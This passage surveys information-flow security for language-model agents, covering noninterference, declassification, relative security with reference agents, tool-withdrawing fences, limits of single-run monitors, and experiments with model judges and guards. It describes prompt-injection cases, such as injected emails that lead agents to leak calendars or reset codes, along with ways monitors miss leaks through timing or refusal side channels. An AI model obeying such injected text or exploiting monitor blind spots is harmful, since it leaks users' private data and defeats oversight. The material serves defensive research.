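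These results are poor evidence about noninterference. The configuration in the experiments could restore calls that the path check had blocked, so the check's guarantee no longer held. On a subset of AgentDojo tasks, the path check alone stopped every attack but cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 76.8% to 13.6%. The authorisation check alone also stopped every attack and left the share at 64.6%. But authorisation is a property of a single run, and an email that the user authorised can still carry a secret in its wording. The adaptive search did not target such leaks, because all 30 of its targets were actions the user had not authorised.

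### Three games with paired inputs

Alpay and Alpay test a narrower property that is easier to measure. They choose a forbidden event, such as a certain string appearing in the output, and compare its probability when the agent reads an attacker's text and when it reads a harmless one:

|P(event | attacker's text) − P(event | harmless text)| ≤ ε

This must hold for every efficient attacker whenever both texts contain the same permitted information. The agent may use permitted information, since otherwise it could never summarise a document. The property covers only one event, not the whole distribution, so an agent could satisfy it and still leak information through its choice of words.

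The benchmark has three games:

- In the instruction game, the user asks for a one-sentence summary of a support ticket. A footer in the ticket tells the model to ignore its instructions and print a marker.
- In the retrieval game, the user asks about one customer's records. The context also contains another customer's passphrase and a comment telling the model to reveal it.
- In the capability game, the model may only create a ticket. A tool result tells it to send an external email instead, and choosing that action counts as a violation even though nothing is sent.

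Each attack has a control with the same request but without the planted material. The measured advantage is the violation rate under attack minus the rate in the controls. Alpay and Alpay used two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, with eight pairs per game and six conditions, for 576 runs in all. The controls produced no violations. The table gives the number of violations in 16 attacked runs, eight per model.

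| Defence | Instruction | Retrieval | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Delimiters marking the untrusted text | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Filter for suspicious lines | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Removal of other customers' data | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Removal of forbidden tool names | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Combined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alpay and Alpay also recorded whether the forbidden string was still in the text that reached the model. The combined defence removed it every time, so the model could have printed it only by inventing it. Its zero leak counts show that the filters matched these particular strings. The undefended models also scored zero in the instruction game, but only because they happened not to print the marker, which was still in their input. Delimiters never removed the string, and with them leaks in the retrieval game rose from three to nine.

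### What a measured advantage can establish

The models in these games always chose the most probable next token, so their output was meant to be deterministic. If it was, a violation under attack with none in the matching control proves that the planted text changed the output. Together, the two runs refute a 2-safety property.

When an agent's outputs are random, comparing one run from each of two conditions can't show whether the conditions differ. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) gives an example in which an attack succeeds with probability 0.5 in one condition and 0.6 in the other. A run from each condition will have different outcomes half the time, since 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. Two runs from the first condition will also have different outcomes half the time, so counting mismatches doesn't reveal the difference between conditions.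 A tester has to run each condition repeatedly and compare success rates.

A measured advantage of zero is much weaker evidence than a violation. The games detect only exact strings, so a paraphrased passphrase goes undetected. Eight pairs is also a very small sample: with no violations, Alpay and Alpay's error bound still allows a true advantage of up to 0.96 at 95% confidence. A calculation specific to zero violations lowers that limit to about 0.31, but only for attacks drawn at random from the same generator.

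Details that people don't usually think of as inputs can also affect results. Bounite and Iklassov changed only a random seed in the Python program that ran a different benchmark, Agent Security Bench. The seed affected the order in which the agent saw its tools, which changed up to 17% of the verdicts on whether an attack had succeeded. The overall success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points because most of the changes cancelled out. They point out that finding no influence for the values tested doesn't prove that other values have none.

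Running the same benchmark more times would reduce the statistical error, but the result would still be an average over the contexts someone wrote down, while noninterference concerns the worst case over all contexts. An agent that leaks only when an email contains a particular phrase would show no leaks on any benchmark without that phrase, and an attacker who knew the phrase could make it leak every time.

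## Allowing the disclosures a task needs

In the examples so far, the calendar assistant could offer 10:00 because the specification treated free slots as low data. Many people would rather treat the whole calendar as secret and have the assistant reveal free times only to someone who asks for a meeting. Noninterference then forbids the reply, because it depends on the calendar. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses such an assistant to argue that noninterference is too strong for useful agents.

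This problem predates agents. A login page violates noninterference because refusing a wrong password reveals a little about the right one. Deliberately releasing secret information under a stated policy is usually called declassification. The hard part is writing a policy that an attacker can't use to extract other secret information.

### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort release policies by four questions. For the calendar assistant, the answers might be:

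- What may it release? Free times, but not the reasons for busy ones.
- Who controls the release? The user, not the stranger who wrote the email.
- Where in the system may the release happen? Only in the function that answers meeting requests.
- When may it happen? Only after the user has agreed to meet.

A policy that answers only one of these questions can leave a gap. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may log at most four digits of a customer's credit card number. The policy doesn't cover who chooses the digits, so an attacker can ask for different ones at each purchase and learn a sixteen-digit number in four purchases.

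Delimited release, which Sabelfeld and Myers introduce in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, is a precise way to state what a program may release. The programmer marks certain expressions *e₁*, …, *eₙ* in the program, such as the average of a list of secret salaries. The program *c* satisfies delimited release if, for all starting memories *M₁* and *M₂*,

*M₁* ∼ *M₂* ∧ *e₁*(*M₁*) = *e₁*(*M₂*) ∧ … ∧ *eₙ*(*M₁*) = *eₙ*(*M₂*) ⟹ *c*(*M₁*) ≈ *c*(*M₂*).

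Here *M₁* ∼ *M₂* means that the two memories contain the same low data, and *c*(*M₁*) ≈ *c*(*M₂*) means that the low results agree if both runs finish. So if two secrets give the same value for every marked expression, an observer must not be able to tell them apart. Without marked expressions, the formula is ordinary noninterference.

For the calendar assistant, the marked expression could be the list of free times. The assistant may then reveal that list, but it must make the same offer for any two calendars with the same free times. It violates the policy if it offers 11:00 instead of 10:00 because another slot contains an interview.

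The formula evaluates the marked expressions on the initial memory, which prevents a trick known as laundering. Suppose a program may publish the average salary of two employees, but first overwrites both salaries with that of the first employee. It then publishes 2 if the salaries are 2 and 3, but 3 if they are 3 and 2. The true average is 2.5 in both cases, so the outputs should match, and the program fails.

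Delimited release can also permit more than the programmer meant. Sabelfeld and Sands consider a marked expression that computes a one-to-one function of a secret, such as encryption with a fixed key. Two memories that give the same encrypted file must contain the same original file, so the formula allows the program to publish the original, although the programmer meant to release only the encrypted version.

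Sabelfeld and Myers also point out that the definition treats every marked expression as released, so it can't express a rule such as "either of these two secrets, but not both". Simple conditions can go into the expression itself, for example "the free times if the email is a meeting request, and nothing otherwise". But someone has to write such a policy for every task, which is Dongol's main objection to using declassification for agents.

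### Keeping untrusted input out of the decision

Robust declassification addresses who controls the release. As Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic explain in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, an attacker must not be able to affect what a system releases or whether it releases anything. They use a one-line program:

`if x then y := declassify(z)`

The release is robust only if an attacker can neither set `x`, which controls whether the release happens, nor copy a different secret into `z`, which controls what is released.

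Let *s* and *s′* be starting states that may contain different secrets, and let *s*[*a*] be the run from *s* under the attack *a*. Leaving aside runs that never finish, the requirement for all *s*, *s′*, *a* and *a′* is

*s*[*a*] ≈ *s′*[*a*] ⟹ *s*[*a′*] ≈ *s′*[*a′*].

If an attacker can't distinguish two secrets using one attack, they must not be able to distinguish them using any other. An attacker who interferes therefore learns no more than one who only watches. According to the lecture notes *Secure Typed Languages* (Meyers, 2019), checking this requirement means comparing four runs (two secrets under each of two attacks), whereas noninterference compares two.

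Myers and colleagues enforce the requirement by checking the program before it runs. The check permits a release only if the data is trusted and untrusted input can't influence whether the release happens. They prove that every program that passes is robust.

Robustness doesn't limit how much is released. An assistant that posts the entire calendar on a public website every morning is robust, because no email changes what it releases. An assistant that answers meeting requests isn't robust, because a stranger can cause a release by writing to it. Allowing this requires an endorsement, which is a deliberate decision to trust the answer to "is this a meeting request?" even though it depends on the stranger's text.

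### Limiting the number of bits

A simpler policy limits only how much information gets out. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2012) studies such limits for deterministic programs. One of its measures is based on how much an output improves an attacker's best guess.

Take a password that is equally likely to be any of four values. A blind guess is right with probability 1/4. A login attempt either confirms the password or leaves three candidates, so a guess made afterwards is right with probability

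1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2.

The probability has doubled, which counts as 1 bit. A program that prints the password raises the probability from 1/4 to 1, which counts as 2 bits.

If all secrets are equally likely beforehand, the leakage by this measure is log₂ of the number of different outputs the program can produce. An agent that may answer an outsider only with one of *n* fixed messages therefore leaks at most log₂ *n* bits per answer, provided the outsider observes nothing else, such as how long the answer took. A tag with eight possible values leaks at most 3 bits, and a yes-or-no answer at most 1.

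Such limits are hyperproperties. A program that leaks at most 3 bits has at most eight different outputs, so nine runs with nine different outputs prove a violation. In general, Yasuoka and Terauchi show that a fixed limit of *q* bits is *k*-safety with *k* = ⌊2^*q*⌋ + 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For a limit of zero bits, which is noninterference, this gives two runs. The number grows quickly with *q*, and refuting a limit of 20 bits can take 1,048,577 runs.

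The more common measure, based on Shannon entropy, averages the information over all possible secrets, and a limit on that average isn't *k*-safety for any *k*. If the number of possible secrets is unbounded, no finite set of runs can refute such a limit, because further secrets that all give the same output could bring the average back down.

A limit on how much each answer reveals also needs a limit on the number of answers, since 128 yes-or-no answers can reveal a 128-bit key. Sabelfeld and Myers describe this kind of attack on an electronic wallet that reveals only whether the balance covers a given price. An attacker who chooses the prices can work out an *n*-bit balance in *n* steps, starting with the highest bit. Delimited release forbids this, because the expression marked for release compares the balance only with the original price. In experiments on seven language models, *Bits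 Leaked per Query* (2025) found that the number of queries an attack needed was inversely proportional to the bits leaked per query.

A bit limit also applies equally to harmless and harmful information. One bit is enough to reveal whether a busy calendar slot is for a job interview.

### A reference agent that never obeys injected text

Dongol's alternative takes the release policy from the task itself. His framework, PlanTERS, applies to agents that plan first and act afterwards. From the user's request, a trusted planner writes a fixed list of steps before the agent reads any untrusted text. For the calendar assistant, the plan might be:

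1. Read the calendar.
2. Read the next email.
3. If the email is a meeting request, send the calendar to the person who wrote it.

A language model does the parts that need language, such as deciding whether an email is a meeting request. A runtime monitor allows or denies each tool call and each read of untrusted text. In the basic version, a successful prompt injection makes the model insert a call that the plan doesn't contain, and that call's arguments may include anything in the agent's memory.

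Dongol compares this agent with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same monitor but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent lacks. The idea comes from research on processors that execute instructions ahead of time, which can expose data that would stay secret if the same program ran in order.

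To state this precisely, write leak(*t₁*, *t₂*, σ₁, σ₂) if runs *t₁* and *t₂* have secrets σ₁ and σ₂, the attacker sends the same messages in both, and the attacker's observations differ. With *O* for the runs of the real agent and *V* for those of the reference agent, the requirement for all *t₁*, *t₂* ∈ *O* and all σ₁ and σ₂ is

leak(*t₁*, *t₂*, σ₁, σ₂) ⟹ ∃ *v₁*, *v₂* ∈ *V*: leak(*v₁*, *v₂*, σ₁, σ₂).

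The runs *v₁* and *v₂* must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as *t₁* and *t₂*, but the attacker's messages may differ. Allowing this makes the definition suitable for useful agents.

In Dongol's Meeting Reply example, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker emails the instruction "send your calendar" without requesting a meeting, and the agent obeys. Alice didn't authorise this, but the attacker could have got the same calendar by requesting a meeting. The reference agent therefore has a matching leak, so the real agent is relatively secure against this injection.

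In Reset Code, the agent also holds a private reset code from another task, and the email contains an instruction to include the code in the reply. No email could make the reference agent send the code, so the real agent isn't relatively secure.

The definition has a weakness, which Dongol illustrates with a guessing game. Suppose the plan reads a guess from the attacker and replies only whether it matches a secret, as a login page does. An injection then makes the agent send the entire secret. For any two secrets, some guess distinguishes them in the reference agent, so the compromised agent still counts as relatively secure, although the attacker has learned the whole secret instead of one bit. A stricter version, uniform relative security, rules out this agent by requiring a fixed rule, one that doesn't depend on the secret, for translating the attacker's messages into messages to the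 reference agent.

Relative security limits only the extra disclosures an injection can cause, so the plan's own disclosures need a separate check. That check can ignore injections. Dongol proves that if the reference agent reveals nothing beyond a stated part of the secrets, such as the free times, then neither does any relatively secure agent with the same plan and monitor.

### Withdrawing tools before untrusted text arrives

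In another example, Alice asks for a summary of an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. The agent has a tool for fetching web pages, and the email contains an injected instruction to fetch an address on the attacker's site with the account number attached. The plan includes no fetches, so the reference agent reveals nothing, and the leak is entirely due to the injection.

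One remedy is a fence, a rule by which the monitor withdraws certain tools when the agent reads untrusted text. The model may still try to fetch the page, but the monitor denies the call. Dongol's fence theorem states that this makes every plan relatively secure under the following conditions:

- The monitor withdraws every tool that an injected instruction can call, at the first untrusted read.
- Nothing gives those tools back later.
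- Each injected instruction is a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so when it obeys doesn't depend on a secret or on the monitor's replies.
- The attacker sees only the content and order of the calls that go through, not refusals or timing.

The theorem covers runs that end. For agents that run indefinitely, the model must also not follow injections forever. The proof works because an injected call can happen only after the agent has read untrusted text, and by then the monitor denies the call with no visible effect. The reference agent can wait during each denied call, and then both agents continue in step. These proofs also establish the uniform version.

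If an injected instruction can be a small program instead of a single call, it may write a secret into a variable that the plan later sends. The leak then happens through the plan's own message, so a fence on other tools doesn't stop it. Discarding the injected program's changes to memory prevents this leak, as long as the fence covers reads as well as calls.

Restoring tools is risky too. One of Dongol's agents reads a new report each day, and each report restores its sending tool. On the second day the model's context still contains the first day's email, so the model can follow the instructions in it and send out the new report. The agent is secure if it starts a fresh model session before the tool is restored.

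The position of the fence is just as important. Dongol tests three plans that lock the sending tool at different points:

| Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|
| Read email, read secret, lock | The model can send the secret before the lock |
| Read email, lock, read secret | The new secret is safe, but the model can send data already in memory |
| Lock, read email | Secure |

In a processor, a barrier just before the leaking instruction is enough. In an agent, a prompt injection adds the leaking call, and the model can make that call at any time after reading the injection. Only a lock applied before the first untrusted read covers that whole period.

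Fences can also block legitimate work. A fence on the sending tool would stop the reply in Meeting Reply. Dongol models a reported attack in which an issue on a public GitHub repository contained instructions for an agent to publish private data in a pull request, a proposed change to the code. A fence that withdraws the pull-request tool stops the attack, but it would also block a pull request that dealt with the open issues, as the user had asked.

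### Approving a tool and approving a message

A user's approval lets an agent send something after it has read untrusted text. The value of that approval depends on exactly what the user approves. In Dongol's example, the agent reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the agent sends it.

If Alice's approval permits the next use of the sending tool, whatever the content, an injection in the email can make the model send her private data right after she approves. This uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks the reply she wanted to send.

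If Alice approves the exact reply, the injected call goes through only when the private data is identical to that reply. Either way, the recipient receives only the approved text. Dongol proves this version secure against every injection that uses the sending tool, provided the model doesn't follow injected instructions forever and the attacker sees only the content and order of messages.

An attacker who can also measure time may still learn whether the private data is identical to the reply, because the injected copy goes out one step early when the two match. The reference agent never reveals this.

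Dongol defines three kinds of observer, and a result for one doesn't automatically hold for another:

- An event-level attacker sees the content and order of visible calls.
- A step-level attacker also sees when each step happens.
- An attacker with views may also see refused calls, for example in an error message, or which of the attacker's own web pages the agent reads.

The event-level definition misses some leaks because it compares only runs in which the same number of calls reaches the attacker between reads. Suppose an injection makes the agent fetch a permitted newsletter if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise, and the plan then always sends a completion message. An attacker who sees both fetches and messages receives two calls if the secret is 0 and one otherwise, but the event-level definition never compares these runs. The step-level definition detects this leak but misses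 others, because it compares only runs with the same number of steps.

A security result can fail completely if the attacker can see refusals. In one example, a private setting determines whether the agent may use an internal tool, and an injected email makes the model try to use it. The attacker can't see the tool, so learns nothing, but if an error message reveals the refusal, the attacker learns the setting.

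### The 25 verdicts and four other definitions

Dongol judges ten of 25 small agents secure and finds that nine leak. For the other six, the answer depends on the attacker or on what the attacker sees. Many of the secure verdicts cover only the injection in the example. The verdict on Meeting Reply, for instance, covers only the instruction "send your calendar".

One of the six is an agent that marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it. The agent is secure if the model respects the marking. But a worst-case model can treat marked text exactly as another model treats unmarked text, so marking alone doesn't guarantee security.

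The definitions, theorems and examples take up about 31,600 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The coding agent Claude Code helped generate the proofs, and Isabelle checked each one. Each proof showing that an agent leaks information is also useful to testers, because it contains two secrets, an attacker's input, and the observation that distinguishes the two runs.

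Dongol also applies older definitions to some of the same agents, including Meeting Reply, Reset Code and Tagged Branch. In Tagged Branch, a separate model without tools answers a question about an email and the user's private notes, and the plan sends the attacker 1 or 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public, but an injection can make the answer depend on the notes.

| Definition | Meeting Reply | Reset Code | Tagged Branch |
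|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | fails | fails | fails |
| Delimited release, with a policy for the task | passes if the policy releases the calendar | fails | fails |
| Robust declassification | fails unless the developer endorses the test | fails | fails unless the developer endorses the test |
| Explicit secrecy | fails | fails | passes |
| Relative security | passes | fails | fails |

Explicit secrecy does not cover secrets that only determine which action the agent takes, so it fails to detect the leak in Tagged Branch. Delimited release gives the same verdicts as relative security here, but only with a suitable policy for each task. Relative security needs no such policy, but it relies on the plan being good.

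That reliance on a plan is the main restriction. The definition doesn't apply to agents that use the basic loop, where the model chooses each step after reading the previous results. These agents have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. The theorems also assume that attackers can't write to trusted sources, so a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers can't be treated as trusted.

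Dongol leaves several other problems out of scope. An injection that makes the agent delete files without leaking anything doesn't violate relative security. The framework also excludes side channels, probabilistic guarantees, mistakes by the planner, and tools whose reply depends on the query, such as a search engine run by the attacker.

Removing a tool can make a secure agent insecure. Suppose the plan deliberately sends the attacker a secret, and an injection leaks the same secret through a web request. The agent is relatively secure, because the reference agent also reveals the secret. If the monitor removes the sending tool but leaves web access, the reference agent no longer reveals the secret, so the injected leak becomes a violation.

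At the other extreme, a monitor that denies every call makes any agent relatively secure, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't make any calls either. Checking whether the agent can still do its job requires a separate test.

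## What a monitor that sees one run can enforce

The monitors in Dongol's framework use the run in progress to decide whether to allow each call. They can protect secrets because the plan reduces secrecy to a rule about which calls may happen in which order. Many secrecy requirements can't be reduced exactly to such a rule, for reasons that predate language models.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and operating-system kernels work this way, as does a monitor that stops an agent before a forbidden tool call. Schneider proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which are rules where any violation occurs within a finite number of steps and cannot be undone by later steps.

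### Why halting a run enforces only safety properties

When a program is about to take a step, the monitor has a record of the steps so far and of the proposed one. It has no information about later steps or other runs. Schneider derives three conditions on any rule it can enforce:

1. The rule must accept or reject each run on its own, because the monitor has only one run to judge.
2. If the rule rejects a prefix (the beginning of a run), it must reject every continuation of that prefix. Take the rule "pay for every room you book". A run that stops after the booking breaks it, while a run that goes on to pay satisfies it. Since the program might stop right after booking, the monitor would have to forbid the booking, and it would then block the harmless run too.
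3. If the rule rejects a run, it must already reject some finite prefix of it, because the monitor has to intervene at some definite step.

A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It moves from the first to the second when the program reads a file, and in the second it halts the program if it tries to send. The definition of sending has to cover every way of getting a message out. For an agent with a shell, that includes any command that opens a network connection.

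Information-flow requirements relate several runs, such as runs A and B of the calendar assistant. They therefore fail the first condition, so no halting monitor can enforce them exactly.

Several halting monitors together enforce all their rules at once, but the combined rule is still a safety property. A more intelligent monitor has the same limit, because the proof depends only on the information the monitor has. Schneider excludes compilers and theorem provers from the class because they analyse the program itself and so can reason about runs that never take place.

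### Editing actions, and actions a monitor can't prevent

A monitor that can do more than halt the program can enforce more rules. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, consider monitors that suppress actions and insert them later. Such a monitor could hold back the room booking, report to the program that the booking went through, and release the booking and the payment once the program tries to pay. These monitors can enforce what they call renewal properties, under which an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are many rules about completing transactions.

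The method works only for actions that the monitor can postpone without anyone noticing. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a counterexample, since a monitor can't hold back an email until the reply arrives if the recipient has nothing to reply to.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts the theory to agents whose tool calls are irreversible. A gate that must decide before each call can enforce a rule exactly only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can compute which prefixes of a run are acceptable. Such a gate can cap daily transfers to each recipient or ban sending anything after the user revokes access. No such gate can exactly enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, because it can't retract a payment after it has gone out, and blocking the payment would disrupt runs in which the confirmation would have followed. Letting the gate substitute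 one call for another doesn't make any more rules enforceable.

Some safety properties are unenforceable too. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource" is a safety property, but no monitor can stop the clock. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, therefore separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. They compare two rules:

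- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. A monitor can enforce this. It can't prevent the failure or the passing of time, but it can block the logins.
- After a request, the system must deliver within three time units. A monitor can't enforce this, because the passing of time is what breaks the rule.

In general, a monitor can enforce a policy only if every violation happens at an action the monitor can prevent. For example, an agent's monitor can't stop a stranger from writing an email, but it can withdraw tools from the agent before the agent reads the email.

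None of these extensions covers information flow. Ligatti and colleagues explain that even an editing monitor sees only individual runs, so it can't exactly enforce a requirement that relates different runs.

### The purpose condition

Pandey and colleagues, whose scheduling assistant produced runs A and B, apply these limits to permission checks on agents. They require that an agent's disclosures depend on private context only as far as its declared purpose authorises.

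For a run *t*, let low(*t*) be the declared purpose and other public inputs, hi(*t*) the private context the agent may read, and obs(*t*) what it discloses. The policy supplies two functions. *D* gives the part of the private context that the purpose authorises the agent to use, and α gives the features of a disclosure that matter to the policy. A system with the set of runs *T* satisfies the purpose condition if, for all *t*, *t′* ∈ *T*,

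low(*t*) = low(*t′*) ∧ *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t′*)) ⟹ α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t′*)).

If two runs agree on the public inputs and on the authorised view of the secret, they must agree on what they disclose.

For the scheduling assistant, *D* returns the free slots but not why the others are busy. The function α keeps the slots offered, any reason attached to them, the level of detail and the recipient. Runs A and B have the same request and the same free slots but different offers, so together they violate the condition.

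The condition resembles delimited release, with *D* as the expression marked for release. It adds α, which lets the policy ignore harmless differences in wording. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that choosing these two functions can take considerable judgment. If α ignores too much, an assistant could signal an interview through its choice of greeting and still satisfy the condition.

### No single run is at fault

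Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor of single runs that never raises a false alarm detects no violation of the purpose condition. The proof is short:

1. Take any run *t*, and imagine a system that can produce only *t*.
2. The only comparison to make is between *t* and itself. The disclosures are equal, so the system satisfies the condition.
3. An alarm on *t* would be a false alarm for that system, so the monitor must accept *t*.
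4. Since *t* could be any run, the monitor must accept every run.

The same argument holds for a realistic system, not just one with a single run. One example is an assistant that offers 11:00 whenever 10:00 and 11:00 are both free, whatever the reason for any other busy slot. It satisfies the condition, handles every calendar and can produce exactly run B, so a monitor that flagged run B would be wrong about this assistant.

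The result holds however intelligent the monitor is and however much of the run it records, but it depends on a strict definition of a false alarm. Suppose the assistant writes, "I can't do 9:00 because of a job interview." The theorem counts an alarm here as potentially false, because an assistant that gave this excuse for every busy slot on every calendar would reveal nothing about the real reasons. In practice, nobody would deploy such an assistant, so a monitor would be right to flag the sentence as a leak.

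### Random agents and the limits of a good guess

As in probabilistic noninterference, Pandey and colleagues require equal probabilities instead of equal disclosures for an agent that makes random choices. They prove that no monitor that sees only one run can always decide correctly whether an agent meets this requirement.

Suppose 10:00 and 11:00 are free and the monitor sees an assistant offer 11:00. One assistant might choose between the slots by tossing a coin. Another might offer 11:00 if the busy slot is an interview and 10:00 otherwise. Either could have produced this run, but only the second leaks information about the interview, so the monitor can't tell whether there is a leak. Letting it see why the slot is busy wouldn't help, because the coin-tossing assistant also offers 11:00 on half of the interview days. Comparing many runs provides statistical evidence but never certainty,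 since a weak enough leak can produce almost the same sample as no leak.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asks how well a monitor can do if some errors are acceptable. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaking runs the monitor blocks and the share of clean runs it approves. If *A* is the set of runs it approves, its balanced accuracy is

½ + ½ [P_clean(*A*) − P_leak(*A*)] ≤ ½ + *d*/2,

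where *d* is the total variation distance between clean and leaking runs. The same limit applies to an observer guessing which of two secrets an agent holds.

Xu tested nine language models on exchanges in which a user asks for a personal detail and the assistant gives either the user's own value or another customer's. When both values were drawn at random from the same small pool, *d* was 0, so the models could only score at chance, and they did. Xu then made the leaks obvious by drawing the other customer's value from the wrong category, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. This raised *d* to 1, and a 20-line program that checked the category scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9%. Telling seven of the models to check whether the value was the right kind raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

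So the models missed many leaks that a single run did reveal. When *d* was 0, they still scored 50.4% after being told to imagine a second run and compare it with the first. They averaged 90.0% when given an actual second run and an explicit rule for comparing the two.

Pandey and colleagues' theorem and Xu's bound are compatible because they use different standards. The theorem's standard allows no false alarms for any conceivable agent, while the bound averages over particular distributions of clean and leaking runs. A monitor may therefore catch many conspicuous leaks in practice even if it cannot guarantee that its alarms are correct.

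### A ladder of monitors

Pandey and colleagues divide an agent's authorisation policy into five concerns: the user's intent, the purpose of a disclosure, the provenance of data, consent, and delegated authority. These give eight kinds of failure. They rank monitors by what each one observes, and each level observes everything the previous level does and more.

| Level | What the monitor also observes | Failure it can now detect | Existing guardrails |
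|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | The current action only | None | Approval of each tool call |
| P1 | An approximation of the user's intent | Actions outside the task | Task Shield |
| P2 | Information-flow and purpose labels | Labelled purpose violations | |
| P3 | A graph of where data came from | Output from forbidden sources | RTBAS |
| P4 | Consent for each action | A single disclosure beyond consent | |
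| P5 | Delegated authority and its renewal | Use of authority without a fresh check | CaMeL |
| P5+ | Running totals of intent and consent | Disclosures that exceed consent only in total | |
| P6 | Transfers between domains | Explicit flows of labelled data, with some false alarms | FIDES, SAFEFLOW |
| P7 | Other runs with the same purpose | Purpose violations that appear only in a pair of runs | None |

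Pandey and colleagues placed each guardrail at the highest level its published design could support, without running it, so the table gives upper limits on capability. A bug could make any of the guardrails perform worse than its level suggests. FIDES, Costa and colleagues' label-tracking system, and CaMeL, which tracks data and control flow, are among the strongest, but neither compares runs. The entry for paired runs is more certain than the others, because the theorem implies that no single-run monitor can detect that failure without risking false alarms.

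To check the levels, Pandey and colleagues built a tool that searches a model of an agent for failures a given monitor would miss. It uses self-composition for violations that involve two runs. For all 72 combinations of level and failure, its results matched those of an exhaustive search. The models were small and synthetic, and the order of the middle levels depends on how the study classifies failures.

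The table also applies two standards to false alarms. It counts P6 as covering explicit flows even though P6 sometimes blocks harmless ones. A single-run monitor could also cover the paired-run failure by blocking every disclosure after the agent reads unauthorised context, but the table doesn't count this as coverage. Pandey and colleagues justify the difference on the grounds that P6 lets most harmless runs through, whereas the stricter monitor stops nearly every disclosure.

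### What judges, an audit and a live agent did

Pandey and colleagues next tested whether language models would approve the leaking runs. They showed nine models the actions from a pair of runs one at a time. They used ten scenarios and repeated each three times with different slots, reasons and wording. The models also saw a harmless control, in which both runs offered the same slot, and an obvious violation, in which the agent forwarded information to an outsider. The table gives the number of cases, out of 30, in which each model objected.

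| Judge | Leaking pair, one action at a time | Harmless control | Obvious violation | Leaking pair, both runs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0 | 0 | 30 | 17 |
| Each of the other six | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The other six included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kimi's three objections aren't evidence that it detected the leak, because it also objected to a harmless case and never saw the two runs together. Approving these actions wasn't a mistake, because each was permissible on its own. The published scores for runs shown together cover only leaking pairs, so they don't measure how often the judges would flag a harmless pair. Xu's 90.0% is more informative here because it is a balanced accuracy score, which also penalises false alarms.

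The same limitation appeared in a workflow built with LangGraph, a widely used agent framework. A guard checked tool permissions, purpose labels, provenance and consent, and allowed all three actions in both runs. The workflow offered the 10:00 slot in one run and the 11:00 slot in the other. A program that compared the two runs flagged the difference.

In a separate audit, Pandey and colleagues tested a real model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for the leak by keeping the free slots fixed and changing only the hidden reason. They found no leaks in 80 episodes, which gives an upper bound of 3.7% on the leak rate at 95% confidence. The bound applies only to the scheduling task they tested and doesn't cover an attacker searching for a case that leaks.

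The first analysis reported a statistically significant leak, but reading the outputs showed that the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions. The analysis had counted an incidental difference in wording. The apparent leak disappeared under an α that kept only the features relevant to the policy.

The last experiment tested a failure that a single-run monitor can catch. A user consents to a limited amount of disclosure, and the agent shares information in several steps, each acceptable alone. Pandey and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B 60 times under each of three conditions:

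- With no guard, it exceeded the user's consent in 22 runs.
- With a guard that checked each action against the declared purpose, it did so in 20. The difference from no guard is well within chance.
- With a guard that added up what the agent had disclosed, it did so in none.

The third guard also let through all 60 runs of a harmless control and all 60 runs of a task with a clear request. It succeeded because the total disclosed so far is part of the current run's history. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the user's consent, even without a guard.

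### The price of a stricter rule

A monitor can prevent leaks that it can't identify if it also blocks some harmless runs. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent information flow enforce a stricter rule that also rules out the flow. The ban on emails after listing the calendar is a rule of this kind, but it also prevents the assistant from making any useful offer.

A narrower rule might restrict the assistant less. If the assistant must always offer the earliest free slot in a fixed sentence, a monitor can check each offer against the list of free slots. Pandey and colleagues point out that single-run monitoring is enough when the other rules prevent the disclosure from varying with unauthorised context. The rule would still block an assistant that offered 11:00 because the user prefers later meetings. It would also have to cover silence, because an assistant that failed to reply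 only on interview days would leak information, and a monitor that can only block messages can't make it reply.

Several 2026 systems illustrate the drawbacks of strict single-run rules, although none tests the purpose condition itself. *AGATE* (2026) includes a check on whether an agent passes on data it has read. In a test of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, the check produced eight blocks across six scenarios. Five stopped legitimate reuse of a file's contents, two came from mistaken matches on file names, and one correctly applied the configured rule.

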